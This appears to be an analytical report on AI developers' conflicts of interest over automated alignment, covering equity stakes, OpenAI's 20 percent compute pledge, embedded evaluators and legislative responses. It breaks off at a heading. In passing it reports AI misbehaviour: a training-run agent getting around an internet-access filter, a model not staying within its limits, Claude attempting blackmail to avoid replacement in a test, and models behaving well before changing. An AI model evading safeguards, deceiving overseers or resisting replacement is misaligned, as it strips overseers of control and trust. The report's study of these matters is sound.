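A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health or the truth of a research finding. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard account in a 1993 article on medicine, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted a similar definition in 2009. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a conflict of interest even if she operates only on people who need it. Wanting the money isn't wrong,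 and having the conflict doesn't mean she has ever given bad advice.

An AI executive who owns shares in her company has a conflict of interest, whatever she concludes about alignment. Showing that she is biased requires separate evidence. California's attorney general, for instance, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court would have to test that allegation, but the company's accounts are enough to establish the conflict.

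### What developers stand to gain

In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) also reports that the company's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. Each of the seven founders expected to keep about 3.2 percent of the voting common shares, worth more than $17 billion at the price range set before the sale, according to WOKV's *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). If bad news about alignment lowered the share price by 10 percent, each founder would lose about $1.7 billion on paper.

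OpenAI needs investors more urgently. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that the company was struggling to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation in September. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter and had put off its own stock-market listing until the first half of 2027.

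Holding back a model for more safety work would also soon reduce Anthropic's sales. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the people who must judge whether automated AI research is safe have already told investors that the business depends on it.

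Developers also have reasons unrelated to shares to judge their plans favorably. Companies compete for a small number of researchers, and OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment announcement was also a job advertisement. A company that gave its plan a 20 percent chance of working would find it harder to hire people to carry it out. Researchers who have spent years on a plan would also like to think their work is making the world safer.

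### Three routes to optimism

A developer can strategically tell the public that a plan is promising while privately doubting it. Through motivated reasoning, a developer can also sincerely believe what it says, having accepted good news too easily because it wants the plan to work. Selection can make a company optimistic about its plan even if everyone there is honest and reasons well, because people who believe in the plan are keener to join and people who lose faith in it tend to leave.

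Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Half give the plan an 80 percent chance of success and half give it 40 percent, so the average estimate is 60 percent. If 25 of the doubters resign, the average rises to 67 percent, though nobody has changed their mind.

| Route | Private view compared with public view | View after joining compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic statement | More pessimistic | Need not change |
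| Motivated reasoning | The same | More optimistic |
| Selection | The same | The same |

Internal messages and testimony under oath could reveal a gap between private and public views. To separate motivated reasoning from selection, someone would have to record researchers' estimates before they joined a company and again later. Asking people who had turned down job offers would also help, as would comparing staff who own a lot of stock with colleagues who own little. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer.

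### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". Public and private statements would differ in this way if the public ones were strategic. However, this is one person's account of private conversations, and it concerns the dangers of AI in general rather than the prospects of automated alignment.

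Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left out that he had seen no such compromise.

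Some people who stayed have been nearly as blunt. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, reposted Coxon's comments and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports his view that Anthropic was doing what it could, but that it did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI had issued a warning a few days earlier.

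Hubinger's estimate is higher than the 5–8 percent given by David Dalrymple, who works outside the companies. If financial interest always produced optimism, Hubinger's estimate should be the lower one. But two people are too few to show a pattern, and they answered different questions. Hubinger gave a ten-year limit, while Dalrymple assumed no further progress on alignment. A useful comparison would require asking staff, former staff and outside researchers with similar expertise the same question about automated alignment.

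The conflict of interest may affect developers' beliefs about their rivals more than their beliefs about alignment. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, which is the central claim in the argument for building first. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. A developer can be realistic about how hard alignment is and still reach a convenient conclusion by exaggerating how reckless its rivals are.

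These warnings might be good for business, because they suggest that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and the prospectus gives his denial some support. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A company that believed such warnings attracted investors would presumably have emphasised them there.

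### How much weight to give an interested witness

A developer's reassurance about its own plan deserves less weight than an outsider's, but its warnings can deserve more. Suppose a plan starts with a 50 percent chance of being sound. If a disinterested expert approves 80 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of unsound ones, her approval raises that chance to 80 percent and her rejection lowers it to 20 percent. An expert at the company might approve 95 percent of sound plans and 60 percent of unsound ones. His approval would raise the chance to only 61 percent, but his rejection would lower it to 11 percent.

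A developer's conflict of interest is a reason to discount claims that listeners have to take on trust, but it doesn't refute an argument. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but anyone can examine his case for automating alignment research. Outside researchers can likewise test a training method on an open model without trusting the company that proposed it. A conflict of interest can still distort which results the public sees. If a company ran ten experiments and published only the four that went well, readers would be too optimistic even if all four were sound.

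Critics have interests too. A charity that works on AI risk may lose donors if the risk seems to be falling, a newsletter can gain readers by alarming them, and companies benefit when customers distrust a competitor. Their financial stakes are usually much smaller than a founder's, though a modest salary matters a lot to someone who depends on it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, and adds that Apollo has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. Its main argument is that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose earlier in development, so tests on a finished model could not have caught it. Whether that is true does not depend on what Apollo gains from it.

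### When disclosure makes advice worse

The simplest remedy is to make advisers reveal their interests so that listeners can allow for them, but this can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, described in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for clients, who earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the client guessed high, and they exaggerated. When the experimenters told clients about the conflict, the advisers exaggerated much more. Clients made some allowance for this but not enough, and ended up worse off.

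In a made-up example, an adviser might tell a client that a jar holding $18 holds $21. A client who doesn't suspect a conflict of interest believes him and overestimates by $3. If the adviser discloses the conflict, he might say $27 instead, and the client might subtract only $4 and overestimate by $5. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure gives advisers a "moral license" to exaggerate, because they feel the client has had fair warning.

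Deck and Tracy ran a new version with 72 participants, in which advisers also had reputations. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients could see the average ratings when choosing an adviser. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and a 50-cent bonus if the client then picked a particular jar. The advisers showed no systematic bias without disclosure, but with disclosure they favoured the jar that earned them the bonus, and clients again failed to correct for it fully.

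These were small laboratory games, and results outside the laboratory are mixed. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced doctors' prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, and another in which a federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies to prescribers. The experiments suggest that people who know a developer profits from optimism will allow for it too little, but they don't give developers a reason to hide their interests, which are already well known. Reputation may not help much either. Deck and Tracy's clients learned at the end of each round what their chosen jar was worth, but a developer that says AI will align superintelligence may not be proved wrong for years.

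### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent auditors can check a developer's claims rather than guess how much to discount them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had given one organisation roughly the access it had promised, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements.

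Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms are from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and Apollo's are from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

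| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Only for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

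Apollo did not say when its work would start. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according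 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a conflict of interest too. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

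Embedded evaluators are best at catching statements a company makes for strategic reasons, since they can compare what it publishes with its records. They are less likely to correct optimism they share with developers, and many come from the same small field as the developers' safety staff. Their assignments are also narrow. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. None of them has the job of judging whether AI will be able to align systems much more capable than today's.

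### Public money

Governments and charities can pay for research by people who lose nothing if they conclude that a developer's plan won't work. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises such funders to focus on alignment work that reduces large-scale risks without making AI much more useful. Companies already have good commercial reasons to make their products behave as intended, so outside funding for that work might only replace their own spending.

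Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer $10 billion and bring the world $20 billion in total benefits, while an accident would cost the developer $100 billion and the world $1 trillion. At a 15 percent risk of an accident, the developer's expected accident cost is $15 billion, more than it would earn, so it holds the model back. If alignment research cuts the risk to 5 percent, that expected cost falls to $5 billion and the developer releases the model, but the world's expected accident cost is $50 billion, more than the $20 billion in benefits. Successful alignment research then leaves the world worse off because the developer decides when the risk is low enough.

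To prevent this, Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let regulators block a release. They also warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. They recommend external auditors and a norm that researchers say whether a method will keep working as AI becomes more capable. That norm would be especially useful for claims about automated alignment, since most of the evidence comes from current models. Guest and colleagues still expect public support for alignment to do much more good than harm if funders take such precautions.

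Public funding doesn't by itself give researchers access to unreleased models. A government that wants its own country's companies to lead in AI may also prefer to hear that alignment is going well.

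## Whether the promise changed safety spending and priorities inside companies

A developer can be biased about its own plan and still spend heavily on safety, so its budgets and staffing are better evidence of its priorities than its statements are. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which pledged computing power in July 2023 when it announced its plan to build an automated alignment researcher.

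### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over four years. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to this. His six sources knew the team's work but spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

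According to these sources, the team got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers with new projects could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

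The team also lost its most influential member, co-leader Ilya Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, and he never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman got his job back. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after this, while another said it had existed from the beginning. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

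According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, a more precise figure reported in 2026 was that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

When a group of senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold it (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). Altman wrote that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024).

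The original announcement partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. But it pledged the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and said the team's work was in addition to existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer. A filter that stops ChatGPT from writing malware could count towards the pledge as Altman described it in 2024, but it hardly fits what OpenAI announced in 2023.

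### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent every year for four years, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

The base for the calculation mattered even more. OpenAI promised a share of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, and its total has grown since. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. The table shows what share of total capacity each version of the pledge would require, assuming that capacity tripled again in 2026. It uses calendar years for simplicity, although the pledge began in July.

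| Version of the pledge | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

With an even spread, OpenAI would owe alignment 5 percent of 0.2 gigawatts, or 0.01 gigawatts, each year. By the fourth year this is

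0.01 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 0.2 percent

of the total. Even that may be too high, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year once better hardware is counted, which would bring the fourth-year share down to about 0.08 percent. The pledge would be much larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered for later years, as one reader assumed at the time.

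The New Yorker's figure therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge in every sense. If the team got 2 percent of the company's 2024 capacity, it had 0.012 gigawatts, slightly more than an even spread required, while 1 percent would have been a little over half the required amount. OpenAI could also say that it had until 2027 to provide the rest, or that other teams were using it.

People who took the headline to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have expected about a hundred times more in the fourth year than they would get if OpenAI spread the pledged computing power evenly over the years. Some of them probably felt more reassured than the pledge justified. OpenAI could have prevented this by stating an amount, a yearly schedule and who would check that it kept the pledge.

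### What the shortfall shows

The team didn't get the resources that many people thought OpenAI had promised it. But the plan's effect is the difference between what OpenAI gave this research and what it would have given without the plan. If OpenAI would otherwise have given it 0.5 percent of its computing power and instead gave it 1.5 percent, the plan would have tripled the research's share, even though OpenAI would have fallen far short of the 20 percent it pledged.

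The plan would have reduced safety spending if executives had refused the team's requests because they expected better AI to do the research later. Kahn doesn't report that anyone gave this reason, and there are several simpler explanations for the refusals. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI had products to run on them. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had lost his influence after the vote against Altman.

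The executives may also have disagreed with the team about how to do safety research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasised testing models under development much more than theorising about how to make later ones safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. That could give them more influence over the next model, but it could also leave nobody responsible for the problem the team was meant to solve. Holmes agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

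OpenAI lost safety researchers as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up" while the company turned towards products. He couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. If he was right, they left because they were alarmed, not because false reassurance had convinced them that their work was no longer needed.

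These are one former employee's estimates, and he was a critic of the company. The drop also overstates the loss to the field, because Leike moved to Anthropic and Kokotajlo said some members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in OpenAI.

A better test would compare how safety research changed at companies that made the promise and at similar companies that didn't, over the same period. For example, a company that announces a plan for automated alignment might cut safety research from 4 to 3 percent of its computing power, while comparable companies without a plan cut theirs from 4 to 2 percent. This would suggest that the company would have made a larger cut without the promise. Such a study would be hard to do for frontier AI because few comparable companies without such a plan are left.

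Internal records of why managers refused requests would be more direct evidence. They could show whether a manager turned down an experiment because ChatGPT needed the chips or because next year's model could run it in a day. Only the second reason would show that the manager was relying on automation, which might be reasonable.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The more recent public figures don't settle the matter because they don't measure spending on safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development and running its products, but it doesn't separate safety from other research. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Even a small change in safety's share would therefore involve a lot of computing power, with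 each percentage point equal to about 17,000 H100s.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave another 20 percent figure that is easy to confuse with the pledge. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's total computing power, monitoring would add about 2 percent. The system is a real precaution, since OpenAI expects staff to pause any flagged activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But it watches current models for misbehaviour, which is different from researching how to align later ones.

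The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of the company, is also spending more. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, compared with grants of about $7.6 million in 2024, which included $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. The $1 billion also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. Even the part for "AI resilience" includes protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, so the total is a poor measure of alignment spending.

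### Whether companies would put AI to work on safety

Without good spending figures, people have to judge what companies will do later partly from what they do now. Michael Dickens asks why a company would use most of its human-level AIs for alignment when most of its employees now work on making AI more capable. If the company says today that it can't fall behind its competitors, he expects it to say the same when its AI can do research and its nearest rival is a few months behind.

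Dickens considers that a company might reply that its priorities should change when it reaches human-level AI, because today's models are far from dangerous but human-level AI will be close to it. He accepts that a perfectly altruistic company might work this way, but he would find this easier to believe if companies were already putting safety ahead of capabilities.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the plan might not need a change of priorities. If a company spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment now and still spends 5 percent when it has human-level AI, alignment research would get far more labour when it was most needed.

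A company with 1,000 researchers and 5% of them on alignment would have 50 working on alignment and 950 on capabilities. If it added AI labour equivalent to 100,000 more researchers and kept the same split, it would have the equivalent of 5,050 on alignment and 95,950 on capabilities. Both efforts would be 101 times as large, so alignment would have grown no faster than capabilities. Greenblatt acknowledges that the plan could still fail, depending on how hard alignment is relative to capabilities.

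He also suggested that the extra labour might help alignment more than capabilities research, which needs huge training runs and so could be held back by a shortage of chips however many AI researchers a company had. Much alignment research today needs less computing power. Another commenter pointed to an exception, a study in which Anthropic researchers said that finding every feature inside a model would take more computing power than training it had.

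Dickens answered that 5 percent might be enough but probably wouldn't be, since he expects alignment to be too hard or capabilities to outpace it. Another commenter doubted that the share would hold steady and suggested that companies might fund alignment only where misalignment visibly hindered more capable products. In that case, they would fix an agent that deletes a customer's files long before they studied whether a future model might deceive them.

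Greenblatt's argument depends on that share holding. If the company in the example put only 100 of its 100,000 AI researchers on safety, as Ajeya Cotra fears, alignment labour would triple while capabilities labour grew more than a hundredfold. The growth of OpenAI's computing power supports Greenblatt's argument, however. In 2025, just 2 percent of its capacity would have been 0.038 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of everything it had in 2023. As capacity grows, even a small share for alignment can amount to far more than a company once promised.

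### Competition and incidents in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. As Transformer reported that month, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition is the most likely reason for this change, since the new condition depends on how close rivals are. The summer's security incidents can't explain it, because they came later. A belief that AI will soon help with alignment could have made the change easier to accept by making continuing seem less dangerous. But a company with no plan for automated alignment could have made the same change because it feared falling behind.

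That summer, by contrast, OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by pausing some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back larger reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, for longer. The biggest restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, names a second cause. On 7 August, after internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities. The company's preparedness framework, first published in 2023, then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Because OpenAI had written the rule before it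 had the model, the rule was harder to reinterpret when it became inconvenient.

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" from the measures, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million by itself. But most of the computing power taken from Astra-class training in August went to other models.

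In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

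Each of these decisions followed an incident or a worrying test result. They are good evidence that OpenAI's hope of automating alignment hasn't stopped it from taking burdensome precautions when a current model misbehaves, but much weaker evidence about its spending on problems that haven't yet caused an incident. Those are the problems a company would be most tempted to leave to future AI.

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It based this reassurance on its existing safeguards, not on what AI might later do for alignment. By the end of the month, Anthropic had announced that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It too appears to have responded to incidents, since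 Axios notes that every major AI company had recently reported some.

Anthropic also transferred about 150 engineers in 2026. That is a large number compared with the several hundred researchers in the alignment field, but its importance depends on what the engineers do and for how long. If they spent three months making test environments more secure, they would do more than 37 person-years of work on a pressing problem, but the company might still have no more people able to judge an AI's alignment research.

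## Whether the promise changed what regulators and legislators think

A developer that maintains its own safety spending can still make AI development less cautious if its promises persuade governments not to regulate the industry. Governments decide whether developers face audits, inspections and liability, so officials who wrongly expected AI to solve alignment could reduce precautions at every company at once.

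### What would count as evidence

To show that this has happened, a critic would have to find an official who:

1. refers to the promise that AI will solve alignment;
2. gives it as a reason to do less, or to wait;
3. then drops, delays or weakens a measure.

An official who expects AI to solve alignment may be falsely reassured, but the public loses no protection if that official still votes for strict rules. If a government weakens a rule and nobody mentions the promise, something else may have caused the change.

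The table ranks the sources a critic could use, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and legal texts | What companies actually have to do | Seldom reveal why anyone voted for them |
| Official reports | An agency's considered view | Editors may smooth over disagreement |
| Hearing transcripts | Exact words, sometimes under oath | Speakers are playing to an audience |
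| Letters | What officials chose to demand | No legal force |
| Remarks | The motive an official admits to | Easy to improvise and easy to disown |

The ranking orders sources by how firmly they show what a government did. To understand why the government did it, a president's offhand remark can be more useful than the order he signs.

### Five senators and the 20 percent pledge

The best-documented case of legislators responding to the promise is a letter to Sam Altman dated 22 July 2024 (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). In it, Senators Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King asked twelve questions and gave OpenAI until 13 August to answer.

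They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, and the actual percentage if not. They cited the Superalignment announcement in a footnote, along with Fortune's report that the team had never received what OpenAI promised.

The senators also asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, and whether government agencies could test its next foundation model. They called the voluntary safety commitments OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023 an important step towards public trust, but their last request was for documents showing how the company would meet them.

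Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI just over a week later. He wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years, that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so Kwon could say yes without giving one.

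The senators had also asked about a larger pledge than the one OpenAI made. They referred to 20 percent of its computing resources, but OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023. Kwon's phrase "we had secured" was accurate, but he didn't point out the difference. BNN Bloomberg then reported that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources, so its readers could easily have believed in the larger pledge too.

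The senators got clearer answers on other subjects. Kwon said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees unless the agreement was mutual. Altman then wrote that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next foundation model. The senators had requested something close to this, but the talks may have begun before they wrote.

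The senators cited the promise as a reason to ask for more, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. OpenAI had attached a number to its plan, so outsiders had something to check. If it had said only that it hoped AI would help with alignment, the senators would have had much less to ask about. But the number was loosely defined, so OpenAI could easily reaffirm it, and a letter from five senators doesn't compel a company to open its accounts.

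Congress was unlikely to pass a broad AI law that year whatever OpenAI said. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* reports that the chances were dwindling as Washington turned to the 2024 election. Meanwhile, the White House relied largely on voluntary commitments, along with an executive order requiring companies to share test results for their most powerful models.

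### What members of Congress said in hearings

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, seven weeks before OpenAI announced Superalignment but about nine months after it published its plan to have AI do alignment research. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), opens with statements from three senators, none of whom suggested that AI would solve its own safety problems. Richard Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act on social media and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". He wanted to require companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers in. Richard Durbin said the founders had created the Senate to slow things down, which is a reason rules might come late even without a promise that AI will solve alignment.

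The House Select Committee on the CCP, which covers competition with China, discussed much more advanced AI in June 2025. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is a good place to look for the promise because one of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. From the opening statements through the first eight members' questions, nobody said that AI would solve alignment.

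Clark offered a different reassurance to Representative Neal Dunn, who was disturbed by an experiment in which Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Dunn asked whether he should be worried, and Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. Publishing such an experiment warns people of a danger but doesn't remove it. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months before changing. Clark said they were very hard to detect, and Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

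Representative Seth Moulton seemed more confident in American companies. He said members were much less worried about whether the United States would follow norms for AI than about whether China would, telling the witnesses, "You are all doing that on your own." This comes closer to false reassurance, but Moulton was relying on what companies were already doing rather than on a promise that AI would solve alignment, and he also said he was fully in favour of federal guardrails.

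Clark used his forecast of extremely powerful systems by about the end of 2026 to argue for more government action. He asked Congress for a federal framework and more capacity to test models, and wanted states to remain free to act if Congress didn't. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was preparing a bill to require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values, and said no AI should be released "until we know it is safe". Enforcing this demanding standard would depend on someone being able to tell whether such a system was aligned.

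Another member, Representative Nathaniel Moran, treated automated research and development as a source of danger. He asked about the strategic surprise it could bring, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

Silence in one hearing is only modest evidence that the promise had no influence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the promise has reassured members of Congress. If it has, someone will mention it at 40 percent of hearings on advanced AI, compared with 5 percent if it hasn't. One hearing without a mention lowers the observer's estimate to

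0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39 percent.

Five independent hearings with no mention of the promise would lower the probability to about 9 percent. Real hearings aren't independent, because the same members return with the same interests. Developers also talk to officials in private meetings that leave no transcript.

### A review shortened from 90 days to 30

The clearest example of a government weakening a planned measure came in 2026. An early draft of a White House executive order would have given the government access to advanced models for 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign an order in late May but called off the ceremony. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June asked for only a month.

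On the day Trump called off the signing, he said he did so because America was ahead of China and he wanted to avoid anything that might "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. He didn't say that the longer review was unnecessary because AI would make itself safe.

The order still added oversight, since the government had no such review in place at the time. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) argues that the order followed the same logic as the policy Trump had scrapped 17 months earlier: the government should see powerful models before the public does. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the order and a national security memorandum four days later as a shift towards caution. But companies can decline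 to take part (Newsday, 2026).

Outsiders also can't see how the review works. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If officials had accepted a company's plans for automated alignment as grounds for a lighter review, the public could not have known.

### Other reasons for light rules

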